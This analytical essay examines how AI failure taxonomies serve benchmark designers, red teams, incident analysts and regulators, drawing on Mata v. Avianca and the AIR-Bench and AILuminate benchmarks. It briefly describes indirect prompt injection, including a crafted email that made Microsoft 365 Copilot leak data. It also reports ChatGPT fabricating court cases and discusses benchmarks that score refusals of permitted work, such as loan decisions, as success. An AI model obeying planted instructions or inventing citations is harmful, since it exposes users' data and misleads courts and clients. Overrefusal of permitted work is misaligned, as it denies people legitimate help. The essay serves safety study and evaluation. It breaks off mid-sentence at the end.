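# How the purpose of an AI failure taxonomy shapes red-teaming, benchmarking and incident analysis

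## What an AI failure taxonomy classifies and who uses one

An AI failure taxonomy is a set of categories for the ways AI systems go wrong, with rules for assigning them. Engineers use the categories to decide which tests to write, security teams use them to plan attacks, and investigators use them to say what caused an accident. Lawmakers write them into statutes to specify which events companies must report. There is no standard taxonomy. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, hosts several taxonomies on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same event differently.

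A well-documented example comes from a lawsuit that Roberto Mata brought against the airline Avianca in 2022, saying that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca moved to dismiss the suit as too late, and on March 1, 2023 Mata's lawyers responded with a filing that cited nonexistent court decisions. Steven Schwartz had done the research with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which fabricated the cases. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without reviewing any of them. In his sanctions order, *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel found that both men had acted in bad faith and remarked that the record would have looked quite different if they had owned up early. ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* reported the $5,000 penalty and an order to write to every judge named as having written one of the six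 fake opinions.

In the AI Incident Database, a program used a taxonomy of AI risks from MIT to classify Incident 541 as "Misinformation", under the narrower heading "False or misleading information". Other fields list the AI as the main cause and the outcome as unintentional.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) offers a taxonomy for teams that run language models in production. It puts the case under "Safety & Compliance", in a subclass for hallucinated legal or medical citations. Bajaj locates the fault in a missing verification step between the model's output and the court, and treats invented citations as a known property of models that the people around the model should have planned for. This diagnosis is useful to operators, who can add a verification step more easily than they can retrain a model, but it only partly fits the court record. Bajaj writes that the lawyer's review gave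 no signal that could distinguish a real case from an invented one. However, Schwartz testified that he had looked for the full text of one decision, "Varghese", failed to find it, and cited it anyway, so a check of sorts did work and he disregarded the result. (His answer leaves open whether he searched before the March filing or before a second submission in April.)

Another scheme would record that person's role. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 public records on AI agents, meaning systems that act through tools and delegated authority. It notes who or what acted in each record, using one of four values, and 36 records have the value "human acted on output". That value describes quite precisely what Schwartz did, although the paper does not discuss Mata and the registry might not admit the case, since a record needs some mechanism specific to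 agents, such as tool use or retrieval.

The labels are compatible because they apply to different points in the sequence that led from ChatGPT to the courtroom: a false statement, a missing safeguard and a person's decision to rely on the output.

### From the flaw to the injured party

The sequence starts with a hazard, which is a condition or behaviour of the system that could lead to harm. Here, the hazard was that ChatGPT could write a legal citation whether or not the decision existed. This behaviour need not cause harm, and may even be useful to a novelist writing about a fictional trial.

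"Vulnerability" is a narrower term. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) uses it for weaknesses that attackers can exploit, and Mata involved no attacker. The best-known vulnerability of systems built on language models is to prompt injection, an attack in which someone places instructions in a system's input to redirect it. The attack is indirect when the instructions are in content that the system retrieves, such as an email or a web page, so the attacker needs no direct access to the model.

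In June 2025, for example, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without the user clicking on the malicious content. Kumar and colleagues code harm as realised only when a real party suffered a real consequence. Nobody documented harm to a customer in this case, so they code it as demonstrated.

The next stage in the sequence is the failure, when the system goes wrong. Schwartz wanted legal authority for the claim that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the deadline for a passenger to sue. ChatGPT supplied "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", with a docket number that belongs to another case and legal analysis that Castel called gibberish. Nobody had been harmed yet. If Schwartz had dropped the case when he couldn't find it, and had checked the others, the episode would have been a near miss, an event that could have caused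 harm but did not.

Because he left the fake cases in, Avianca's lawyers had to look for the decisions, seven of which they listed as impossible to locate, and the court ran its own search. Castel also lists harms beyond wasted time, but describes many of them only as possibilities: the client may lose arguments that real precedents would have supported, and the reputations of the judges named on the opinions may suffer. It is therefore not obvious who counts as the injured party. The AI Incident Database lists Schwartz, LoDuca and Mata as the parties allegedly harmed, but not Avianca or the court, whose losses are the best documented.

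An incident is an event in which an AI system is implicated in harm, but definitions differ on whether the harm must actually occur. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, requires actual harm and counts a near miss as a hazard. The AI Incident Database also accepts "near harm" events, as Sidhu and colleagues point out. If Schwartz had caught the fakes in time, his case could have been an incident in the database and a hazard under the OECD definitions. He did not, so there is little doubt that it was an incident. The OECD's monitor of AI news treats false filings made with ChatGPT as an incident because they misled the court (*Federal Judge Bans Unverified AI-Generated Legal Filings After ChatGPT Hallucination Incident*, OECD, 2023).

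The designer of a taxonomy can cut this chain at any link:

- **At the technical cause.** The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, which the AI Incident Database also hosts, has categories for causes such as biased training distributions.
- **At the safeguard.** Bajaj's reading of Mata turns on a check that nobody had built in.
- **At the exchange between person and system.** Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, derived 12 failure modes from 695 documented incidents, and each mode describes a breakdown between an agent and the people who use or encounter it.
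- **At the harm.** In the harm taxonomy of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group known as CSET, an event qualifies only if there is a harmed entity, a harmful event or issue, an AI system, and a direct link to that system's behaviour.

Wang and colleagues argue that errors, harms, risks and functional failures are not interchangeable units, and the MIT label for the Mata case supports their view. Sidhu and colleagues group the MIT scheme with taxonomies of harm, but "false or misleading information" describes what ChatGPT wrote without specifying whether it harmed anyone.

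### Facets, multiple labels and the leftover category

A case has a cause, a trigger, a harm, an actor and a time, and a taxonomy can classify it by several of these aspects, or facets, at once. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), an open catalogue, has one view of its categories for the effect of a problem and another for the stage of the development lifecycle at which it arises. Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce an AVID report on a language model that scored the sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" as more or less positive depending on the country. The report has the labels for bias and group fairness on the effect facet and "Deployment" on the lifecycle facet.

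That report also has two labels on a single facet. A single-label scheme gives each case exactly one category per facet, while a multi-label scheme allows several. OECD's *Utah Lawyer Sanctioned for AI-Generated False Legal Citations* (2025), an entry on a later case much like Mata, lists three types of harm (reputational, public interest, and economic or property) and three groups of affected people. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a language model writes these labels from news articles, so they are better evidence of how the scheme works than of what happened in Utah.

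Whether a record can have one label or several affects what a count means. Each record in the Agent Incident Registry has only one causal role. The agent acted in 380 records, the AI was the target in 69, a human acted on output in 36 and a source merely elicited a response in 2, which add up to the full 487. Kumar and colleagues also tag records with codes from the OWASP Agentic Top 10, a security group's list of risks in AI agents, and a record may have as many codes as the evidence supports. The 451 records within the list's scope have 964 codes between them. The codes' shares add up to more than 200%, so one code's share can't be read as the portion of all failures it explains.

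Exclusive categories give tidier totals, but they need rules for cases that seem to fit two categories, such as Mata. The codebook of *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, has a facet for who stood between the system's act and the people it harmed. "Human-in-the-loop" covers a draft that a person approved before it took effect, and "Human support" covers a person's own act, done with the system as a tool. Schwartz approved text that ChatGPT had written, but he also used ChatGPT as a tool to research and write a brief, so a coder, the person or program that assigns the categories, could defend either choice. Under one of the codebook's rules, the person harmed is never the human in the loop, but the coder must first decide whether to count Schwartz among the harmed.

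Categories are exhaustive when every case fits at least one of them. An easy way to achieve this is to add a residual category, usually called "other". Kumar and colleagues sort the ways in which events began into eight families, including direct and indirect prompt injection, malicious components, misuse and "other", which holds 113 records, or 23% of the catalogue. A record marked "other" may be well documented but match nothing else on the list, whereas "unknown" means that the source doesn't give the information. A large residual usually means that the categories no longer fit the material. For example, Sidhu and colleagues note that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a taxonomy of AI methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They regard it as an open problem whether incident categories can be both exclusive and exhaustive without becoming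 too coarse to be informative.

### Four users

Whether a taxonomy's categories are good depends on the decision they are meant to inform. Four kinds of user recur in the literature. People in these jobs would not all rank their errors the same way, so the table's last column is a judgement about the typical case.

| User | Decision | Unit classified | Evidence in view | Error they can least afford |
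|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark designer | Which test cases to write, and how to compare systems on them | Prompt, or a scripted task | A system's responses to fixed inputs | Test cases that do not measure what their category promises |
| Red team | What to attack next, and which weakness to report first | Attack | The results of its own attempts on a system it can reach | Missing a route that a real attacker would find |
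| Incident analyst | What caused the event, and what would prevent another | Event | News reports, court papers and disclosures, all after the fact | Blaming the wrong cause |
| Regulator | Whether someone has a duty to report or to act | Legal duty | Company filings, complaints and whatever inspectors find | A serious event that no definition covers |

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule. InjecAgent, a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, pairs 17 tools a user might use with 62 attacker cases, for a total of 1,054 test cases. Designers learn only about the conditions they wrote into the test. Wang and colleagues observe that safety benchmarks for agents hold the user's role constant, so they never vary what the user knew or could have stopped. For Mata, a designer could write legal research questions and count how many of the cited cases exist, but that test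 would not cover Schwartz's failed search for "Varghese."

Red-teaming is an open-ended search, by people or programs, for ways to make a system fail. A red team starts from failures that could happen. Microsoft's, for instance, drew up its failure modes for agents from threat modelling, which means imagining who might attack a system and how. In Mata, a red team might look for the questions most likely to produce a convincing fake.

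Incident analysts work after the failure and depend on other people's accounts. Kumar and colleagues started with 602 candidate records and had to merge 115 duplicates before they could count anything. Wang and colleagues found that reports rarely document matters such as approval requirements or background execution consistently enough to code, so they used only two broad bands of autonomy, low and high. The record in Mata is unusually detailed by comparison, because a judge put the lawyers under oath.

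For a regulator, classifying an event can create a duty, because somebody must report any event that meets the legal definition. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats the threshold for mandatory reports and the handling of near misses as design choices. Courts also classify failures by duty. In Mata, the duty came from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which makes attorneys responsible for the accuracy of their filings. Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool for assistance, but he sanctioned the lawyers and their firm.

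## Why categories that serve one decision can fail another

A taxonomy is sufficient for a decision if no two cases in the same category call for different actions. Suppose two lawyers each file a brief full of invented court cases, and one admits it at once while the other insists for weeks that the cases are real. Both briefs would fit the label "False or misleading information", which *Mata v. Avianca* has in the AI Incident Database. But early admission mattered to Judge Castel, who decided *Mata*, and he would presumably not have given both lawyers the same sanction. The label is therefore insufficient for his decision. An engineer building a citation checker can ignore the difference between the two lawyers, because the checker would have caught the invented cases in both briefs.

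Hardly any taxonomy meets this standard in full, so in practice it matters how many cases a taxonomy sends to the wrong action. An invented example makes this easy to count. A company reviews 100 failures of an AI agent that handles its files. In 50 of them the agent lost data, and in the other 50 it disclosed data to someone who should not have seen it. Attackers triggered half of the failures, mostly disclosures:

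| | Attacker | No attacker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data loss | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Disclosure | 40 | 10 | 50 |

Each failure has exactly one remedy. Input filtering, which screens what the agent reads for planted instructions, prevents the 50 failures with an attacker, and tighter permissions prevent the other 50. The company can afford one remedy per category. (A real company might well install both, but it would still have to decide where to spend first.)

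If the company sorts the failures by trigger, it picks the right remedy for all 100. If it sorts them by harm, its best policy is to tighten permissions for data losses and use filtering for disclosures. Each remedy is right 40 times, for a total of 80. Without any sorting, the company has to choose one remedy for everything and is right 50 times. Sorting by harm therefore yields 30 more correct choices than not sorting, even though nobody designed the harm categories with attackers in mind.

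In general, let n(c, a) be the number of cases in category c for which action a is right. If the company sorts cases by category and picks the best action in each, the number of correct choices is the largest n(c, a) in each category, added up over the categories. If it doesn't sort them and takes the same action in every case, the most it can get right is the largest total for any single action. The difference is the number of correct choices the label adds for this decision, and it can't be negative.

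If harm and trigger were independent, each of the four cells would hold 25 failures. Sorting by harm would then be right 50 times, the same as not sorting, so the harm label would not help.

A reused label can help only if the facets are correlated, but correlation isn't enough. Suppose attackers start to destroy data as well, and a year later they cause 30 of the 50 data losses, with disclosures unchanged. The facets are still correlated, because attackers cause a smaller share of data losses (60%) than of disclosures (80%). However, filtering is now the better remedy for both, so the company picks the right remedy for 70 of the 100 incidents whether or not it sorts them by harm. If it keeps last year's rule of tightening permissions after data losses, it is right for only 60 and would do better to ignore the labels.

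Whether the harm label is useful also depends on how bad each mistake is. If leaving an attack unfiltered is ten times as bad as the opposite mistake, then in the original table, tightening permissions for data losses would carry a penalty of 100 units, for the 10 attacks it doesn't stop, and filtering a penalty of only 40. Filtering is again the better choice in both rows, so the harm label doesn't help with the decision, even though no number in the table has changed. Harm categories can therefore be useful to one company and useless to another with identical records, if the two companies weigh the mistakes differently.

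A team can measure what it loses by reusing a taxonomy. It codes a sample of cases for both the facet the taxonomy covers and the one it leaves out, counts the cases in each combination, and repeats this as attacks change. But the records may not contain the information needed to code the omitted facet. In the Agent Incident Registry, for instance, nearly a quarter of the records list only "other" for how the event began, which is not enough for a team to choose between filtering and permissions.

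### Species, diseases and hospital deaths

Biologists have argued about the same problem for much longer. Dupré (1999) argues in *On the Impossibility of a Monistic Account* that there is no single correct way to classify organisms, because people classify them for different purposes. One purpose is to store and pass on information. Someone who learns that an animal is a fox learns a good deal about its physiology and habits. Another is to trace evolution, for which many biologists have defined a species as a group whose members can breed with one another but not with outsiders.

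The two uses can lead to different groups because a visible gap between kinds of organism is not always a barrier to breeding. In the classic example, several kinds of American oak have remained distinct despite living in the same areas for millions of years and exchanging a significant amount of genetic material through hybrids. The biologist Michael Ghiselin was happy to count them all as one large and varied species. Dupré objects that this protects the definition but makes the classification less useful, since people would learn less about a particular tree from its species name. Blackberries pose the opposite difficulty, because they vary a great deal without any sharp gaps at which to divide them.

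Appearance and breeding are two facets in the sense used here. They often go together, and where they do, one set of groups serves both uses. Wilson (1996), in *Promiscuous Realism*, defends an integrative conception of species as a real alternative to Dupré's pluralism. In a reply also titled *Promiscuous Realism*, Dupré (1996) accepts that evolutionary, ecological and morphological facts are connected, but sees no good reason to expect them to yield identical groups. Part of this disagreement is empirical, because the more closely the facets match, the less a biologist loses by using one set of groups for everything.

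In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), the sociologists Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star argue that each category favours one point of view and silences another, and that people find this choice hard to notice once it is part of everyday forms and routines. The systems they studied include the International Classification of Diseases and racial classification under apartheid. The AI Incident Database's list of harmed parties in Mata is a modest example. It omits Avianca and the court, so a researcher who relied on it would never learn that both had spent time looking for nonexistent cases.

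*What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) describes a related effect in accident investigation. It compares eight investigation manuals by their assumptions about how accidents happen, the kinds of factor they consider and the steps they prescribe. All eight use what the paper calls complex linear models, in which several causes combine but lead in one direction to the accident. The factors are generally human, technical, organisational or informational. The paper concludes that the causes an investigation finds reflect the assumptions of its model, and that these causes then typically become the specific problems to fix.

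This is good evidence about the instructions in manuals but weaker evidence about what investigators find, because the study did not compare investigations of the same accident under different manuals. *One event, three investigations* (Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson, 2017) came closer to such a test. In October 2010 a patient at a Swedish university hospital died four days after heart valve surgery. Her intensive care unit had been short of beds, so doctors had moved her to another unit for the night, where a nurse found her lifeless. Three organizations investigated the death. The hospital wanted to prevent a recurrence, the national health board checked whether the hospital had met its legal obligations, and the national accident authority wanted to draw safety lessons for regulators.

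The hospital and the accident authority each named four causes, and three of the four were the same in substance: a poor handover, the informal arrangement for patients placed in another unit, and the staff's handling of the cardiac monitor. Wrigstad and colleagues had expected that bodies with such different functions might construct different causes. The hospital finished in 4 months and wrote 14 pages, while the accident authority took 33 months and wrote 81. The health board reviewed the hospital's work and added no causes of its own. Every cause lay within the roughly six hours between the transfer and the death. The accident authority knew of 17 reports about cardiac monitoring in that unit between 2006 and 2012 and noted that the monitor's manual ran to 366 pages, but none of the three bodies discussed how people and the equipment worked together.

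The result suggests that purpose doesn't fully determine categories. These investigators had different purposes but shared an accident model, in which harm follows when staff depart from a safe norm, and the model seems to have mattered more. This is a single case, though, and the hospital's report was probably a main source for the other two, so the investigations weren't independent. The phrase also applies to Wrigstad and colleagues, who sorted causes by organisational level and distance in time after finding in two earlier studies that Swedish investigations focus on causes close to the event.

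Even a correct diagnosis may not lead to the matching repair. *What you find is not always what you fix*, a later study of accident investigation, examines what besides causes determines which remedies investigators recommend, and notes that earlier research had already identified cognitive and political biases. The example of the 100 failures leaves this out because it assumes the company acts on its labels.

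### What a designer has to trade

Designers can easily make a taxonomy sufficient for past cases by giving each case its own category. Such a taxonomy offers no guidance on the next case, so they have to stop splitting somewhere. For species, Dupré would stop when the benefits of finer groups no longer outweigh the effort of learning and transmitting them.

Much of the difficulty with narrow categories for AI failures is that coders disagree about which one applies. Merging two categories never lowers the raw share of cases on which two coders agree, because coders who chose the same narrow label also agree on the wider one. Mata, for example, could go under either "Human-in-the-loop" or "Human support" in the codebook of *Whose Risks Count?*. Coders would easily agree on a merged category such as "a person was involved", but a company could then no longer tell from the label whether to redesign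 its approval step or train its staff.

Clearer instructions can improve agreement between annotators without merging categories. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes how the designers of CSET's harm taxonomy repeatedly revised its definitions, examples and procedures, and added questions that directed annotators to the essential details of a case. Variation between annotators fell but did not disappear. Paeth and colleagues think this is partly because people bring their own cultural and personal experience to the task. Intangible harms are particularly hard to classify because an annotator often can't tell whether the harm happened or only could have.

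Designers also have to decide how often to change the categories. Sidhu and colleagues ask how categories can stay meaningful as technology changes without constant revision, which would make this year's counts incomparable with last year's. But old categories may no longer fit the technology. According to the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods* (2008), accident investigation methods typically lag behind social and technical developments by 20 years or more.

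Facets become outdated at different speeds, which offers a partial solution. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy has separate facets for a system's purpose (such as face recognition), the technology it uses, and the technical cause of its failure. Paeth and colleagues point out that developers may update a system during a long incident, which changes its methods and the possible causes of failure but is less likely to change its goal. The same is probably true of a whole database over a decade, so analysts could base long-term comparisons on goals and harms and let the list of methods change. The taxonomy's annotators also store excerpts from the reports with their reasons for each label, so later coders can apply new categories to old cases if someone funds the work.

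Whether a taxonomy should allow several labels per failure depends partly on the remedies. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, propose categories for sectors such as telecommunications and energy. Their causes of failure are AI misconfiguration, predictive maintenance errors, security vulnerabilities and human-related AI errors. An engineer who takes down a network by entering the wrong capacity limit has both misconfigured the system and made a human error. If the coder may choose only one cause, the operator sees a reason to validate settings or a reason to improve oversight, but not both. The example of the 100 failures avoided this problem by allowing only one remedy per failure. Real failures often have more than one possible remedy. When an agent with excessive permissions obeys a planted instruction,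 for example, either input filtering or tighter permissions might have prevented the damage. Several labels would record both options, but the operator could not tell from them which is better value for money.

The deeper a taxonomy goes into causes, the more it needs evidence that outsiders rarely have. Paeth and colleagues give the example of crashes involving the same self-driving car models. One car may have braked unexpectedly on a highway and another may have misread a stop sign, and these failures need different repairs. But the reports often lack the technical detail needed to tell the crashes apart. Developers know more than journalists, but they may also lack the logs, or may have sold a system that customers later modified. Calling something a cause also means claiming that the harm would not have happened without it, which nobody can observe directly.

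The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy deals with this by marking each annotation as "known" or "potential", which editors can later upgrade or downgrade. The marks make the uncertainty clear, but only if users keep them. Anyone who counts "potential" causes together with "known" ones is treating the annotators' expert judgment as evidence about the system. Some incidents also fall outside the taxonomy. A deepfake that misleads voters may come from a system that worked as its makers intended, so there is no technical failure to classify. A harm taxonomy could easily include the deepfake, but would be of little help to an engineer.

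### One standard or several

If the best categories depend on the decision, a shared standard is not obviously desirable. Agarwal and Nene want one so that researchers can pool records from different sectors and countries. They propose a common schema, a list of fields to be filled in for every record. To show the need for it, they compare the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC, a separate repository of incidents and controversies that involve AI, algorithms and automation. They find that only five of the schema's 26 public fields are in both: identifier, title, date, deployer and developer. Six fields, including severity and cause, are in neither.

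That comparison understates what the AI Incident Database contains, because it covers only the basic record and omits the taxonomies that the database also hosts, which record harms and technical causes for some incidents. The complaint is otherwise fair. For instance, neither collection records the version of the AI application, so an analyst may be unable to tell whether two failures came from the same system.

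Shared fields are of limited use, however, if the collections disagree about which incidents to include. AIAAIC has entries on smog from gas turbines at a data centre of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and on industrial waste from a Microsoft data centre. Agarwal and Nene consider both entries mistakes, because no AI application caused the harm. They are right if the aim is to stop AI applications from failing, but these may be the most relevant entries for somebody who wants to know how the AI industry affects the people who live near its facilities.

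A common definition wouldn't settle every such case either, because people can apply it differently. Agarwal and Nene suggest that a lawsuit over the use of copyrighted work to train OpenAI's models may not fit the OECD's definition of an AI incident. But the definition, as Sidhu and colleagues quote it, covers harm from the development of AI systems and includes breaches of legal obligations that protect intellectual property. One could argue that an unproven allegation is not yet a breach.

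Agarwal and Nene add categories for critical infrastructure because they think a general-purpose taxonomy may miss what matters in those sectors. Their highest severity level covers major nationwide outages and complete system failures, and their lowest covers minor interruptions and brief slowdowns. These levels make sense for a power grid but don't help a coder rate Mata, in which no system went down. Agarwal and Nene's position is best understood as a call for common fields with specialised values, rather than one taxonomy for everybody.

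The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies side by side. The argument that reasonable people may classify the same event differently is much stronger when they are asking different questions about it. If one analyst asks what harm an event did and another asks what technical fault produced it, each can use a taxonomy suited to their question. Analysts who give different answers to the same question need a better definition or more evidence rather than a second taxonomy.

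Using several taxonomies also divides the labour available for labelling incidents. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, the database held more than 750 incidents, of which 214 had labels from CSET's harm taxonomy and 188 had labels from Goals, Methods, and Failures. Sidhu and colleagues report that in practice no taxonomy covers the whole database. A team that cross-tabulates harms and causes to see how well one predicts the other can therefore use only the incidents with both sets of labels. There can be at most 188 of these, and they may not be typical of the rest.

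Sidhu and colleagues hold that conflicting definitions must ultimately be reconciled, but that taxonomies may coexist because they answer different questions. Definitions fix who owes what to whom, so conflicts between them create friction across jurisdictions. This distinction is a sensible default, but some categories in a taxonomy also fix duties. Under the EU AI Act, for example, the deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the category of harm, so such categories would seem to need reconciling too.

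The "must" is also open to doubt. Including near misses makes more sense in a law meant to give early warning than in one meant to identify injured people. By the sufficiency criterion, these laws need different definitions, even if a company that operates under both has to check each event against both. The extra work may be a good reason to harmonise definitions, especially where two laws have the same aim and differ only in wording, but it doesn't make the definitions contradictory.

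Most of these authors could probably accept shared identifiers for incidents as a form of standardisation. In cybersecurity, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures program, one of the models for the AI Incident Database, has long given each reported vulnerability a single identifier. With shared identifiers, two organisations can classify an event differently and still know that they are talking about the same event. Dupré reaches a similar position on species, with one general set of categories for communication and specialised ones wherever a particular project needs them.

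Identifiers require agreement on what counts as one incident, though, and for AI that agreement is often missing. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, an algorithm contributed to false accusations of tax fraud against many families, some of whom lost children to foster care. Paeth and colleagues describe a tension between treating this as one event and treating the harm to each family as a separate event. The scandal's start date is also unclear, because nobody knows precisely when the faulty components entered the process. The problem is larger for chatbots with millions of users, since even a small chance of a false answer can affect thousands of them. Two databases with the same fields, definition and identifiers could still differ a thousandfold in their incident counts.

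A more philosophical objection is that if categories are good or bad only relative to a purpose, nobody can criticise a taxonomy, because its designers can always reply that the critic had some other purpose in mind. In *Is an all-purpose classification possible?*, Gnoli (2025) describes an influential school in library and information science that holds that every classification reflects particular perspectives and purposes, and none is superior to the others. Rice and bamboo, for example, belong together in some disciplines and apart in others. Philosophers of science have a similar worry about categories that exist only relative to a project. Magnus discusses such categories in "The menace of triviality", a chapter of *Scientific Enquiry and Natural Kinds*.

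A taxonomy is hard to criticise if its designers never say what it is for. Once they state a purpose, others can judge how well the taxonomy serves it. In the original example, sorting by harm gets 20 of 100 remedies wrong, so a company that claims to choose its remedies well on that basis is mistaken by its own standard. Two taxonomies with the same purpose can also be compared by how well they serve it. The facts constrain a taxonomy as much as its purpose does. If data losses and attacks are not the same incidents, choosing a different purpose will not change that. In a passage that Wilson quotes, Dupré says that the best classification of organisms depends both on its purposes and on the peculiarities of the organisms.

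How well CSET's harm taxonomy succeeds depends on which purpose it is judged against. Paeth and colleagues write that the framework is meant to illustrate what incident annotation can do rather than to solve the annotation problems of the AI Incident Database. Almost any taxonomy could provide such an illustration. But they also list tracking trends in AI harm and identifying new types among its goals, and the taxonomy is more open to criticism on these. With only 214 of more than 750 incidents labeled, an apparent rise in some kind of harm may only reflect which incidents the annotators had labeled so far.

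## How benchmark categories become scores

Incident databases hold only the failures that somebody noticed, reported and labelled. Benchmark designers write their own test cases, so they can fill every category, in equal numbers if they choose. This makes benchmarks much better for comparing systems. But the score depends on choices about sources, definitions, prompts and judges, and few people who quote the score will have looked at those choices.

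Two chatbot benchmarks illustrate the steps. *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) takes its categories from 8 government regulations from the EU, the US and China, and 16 policies from 9 AI companies. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0 of a benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops standard tests for AI. An open working group, mostly of researchers and engineers, chose the benchmark's 12 hazards by consensus.

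### From a list of risks to a grade

Zeng and colleagues extracted 314 specific risks from their documents and grouped them into 45 broader categories, then 16, then 4. They then mapped three earlier benchmarks onto the 45 categories. SALAD-Bench, the broadest, covered 32, and HarmBench covered 12. None of the three benchmarks covered automated decision-making, such as deciding who gets a loan, although rules in all three jurisdictions mention it. This mapping would help a company check whether its tests match its legal exposure.

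However, a law that regulates a practice doesn't necessarily require a model to refuse to take part in it. The EU AI Act treats credit scoring as high-risk, so companies may automate it if they meet requirements that include human oversight. In one of the benchmark's example prompts, a bank's assistant receives an applicant's credit score, income and debts and has to decide on a $50,000 loan. The general scoring rule gives full marks only for a refusal. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the model as the entire system, when in practice a person might check its decisions.

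Company policies also change. OpenAI removed military uses from its list of prohibitions in January 2024, and later versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused fewer than 10% of the military prompts. Answering these prompts lowers the model's score on the full list of 314 risks but is not a failure under OpenAI's new policy. Zeng and colleagues planned to update the taxonomy as rules change, which would keep it relevant but make old and new scores harder to compare.

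The next step is to define what counts as a failure in each category. AILuminate's definitions do this by contrasting acceptable answers with unacceptable ones. An answer may describe violent crime, for example, but may not enable, encourage or endorse it. Legal advice is acceptable if it comes with a disclaimer, and the guidance tells annotators not to evaluate its accuracy. A chatbot that invented six court decisions and then recommended consulting a lawyer would therefore pass in the category for specialised advice. (In *Mata*, of course, the user was the lawyer.)

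AIR-Bench has a similar category, "Advice in Regulated Industries", but its general scoring rule gives zero to detailed help with a risky activity "even with an ethical disclaimer". The same answer could therefore pass one benchmark and fail the other, even though most readers would think the two categories were the same.

Designers then write or buy prompts. For each of the 314 risks, Zeng and colleagues had language models draft 5 to 10 basic prompts, which human experts revised. GPT-4o rewrote these in uncommon dialects or with appeals to authority, and the experts reviewed the variants. This produced 5,694 prompts, about 18 per risk. MLCommons bought 12,000 prompts for practice and 12,000 for official grading from three suppliers, with 1,000 per hazard in each set. It keeps the official set secret so that developers can't tune their systems to it. Half of the prompts ask for something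 hazardous outright, and the rest use a simple pretext, such as a claim to be a safety researcher. None of them represents an expert attacker, and version 1.0 of the benchmark tests only single questions in English.

A judge then scores the answers. AIR-Bench uses GPT-4o, with separate instructions for each risk, to give 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for an ambiguous answer and 0 for real help. GPT-4o's agreement with human raters, measured by kappa, was 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. AILuminate uses several models as a jury, and MLCommons doesn't disclose which ones.

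AILuminate's scores group failures by the hazard in the prompt, which may not be the hazard in the response. An answer to a prompt about hate counts as a violation if it is unacceptable under any of the 12 hazards. The human annotators, whose ratings provide the ground truth for the automatic jury, don't have to say which one. The score for hate is therefore the share of hate prompts that led to a violation of any kind, although Ghosh and colleagues describe the taxonomy as a way to group hazardous content in responses.

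Finally, the designers turn judgments into rates and rates into an overall result. AILuminate grades systems on a five-point scale from Poor to Excellent, both overall and for each hazard. AIR-Bench's main measure is the refusal rate, the share of answers that scored 1, so an evasive answer counts the same as one that gives full instructions. Claude 3 Sonnet had the highest average of the 22 models in the original paper, at 89%, and DBRX Instruct the lowest, at 15%. A model that refused everything would get 100%, because all the prompts are risky. The average also doesn't show how widely refusal rates vary between risks. Anthropic's Claude 3 models refused more than 90% of prompts for most of the risks in the company's own policy, but fewer than 20% of requests for advice in regulated industries.

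### Equal numbers and unequal use

When categories have equal numbers of prompts, their failure rates are about equally precise. If a model fails on 5% of the 1,000 prompts in a category, the 95% margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points. With 18 prompts and a failure rate of 10%, the margin is about 14 points, and probably more, since many of the 18 are variants of one another. AIR-Bench's narrowest categories can therefore point to a possible gap, but a small difference between two models in one of them means very little.

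A fixed mix of prompts also makes the averages comparable, because every model gets the same prompts. But the mix reflects the designers' decision to treat the categories equally. The thousand prompts about chemical and nuclear weapons don't show that users ask about these as often as they ask for medical advice. Estimating how often a failure occurs in use requires knowing the exposure, which is the number of occasions on which the failure could have occurred.

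*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 170 test only risks that the designers defined in advance. Another 33 search for new forms of familiar risks, and 7 go further. Most of the benchmarks (166) rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of passes or failures. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. The sample isn't random, because Yu and colleagues added benchmarks until no new patterns appeared, and they describe their counts as indicative.

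A pass-or-fail proportion is fine in itself, but a benchmark's denominator is the number of prompts somebody wrote, whereas the denominator of an airline's crash rate is the number of real flights.

Yu and colleagues propose to correct for this with a simple formula:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Prevalence is the share of real queries that fall into the category. The calculation combines prevalence in WildChat, a collection of about a million exchanges between users and chatbots, with AIR-Bench refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku. The model refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts, leaving 2.2% unrefused, and self-harm comes up in 0.05% of queries. The result is 0.022 × 0.0005 = 0.000011, or about one harmful answer in 91,000 queries.

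The main table in their paper has four categories, but the last two results don't follow from the formula:

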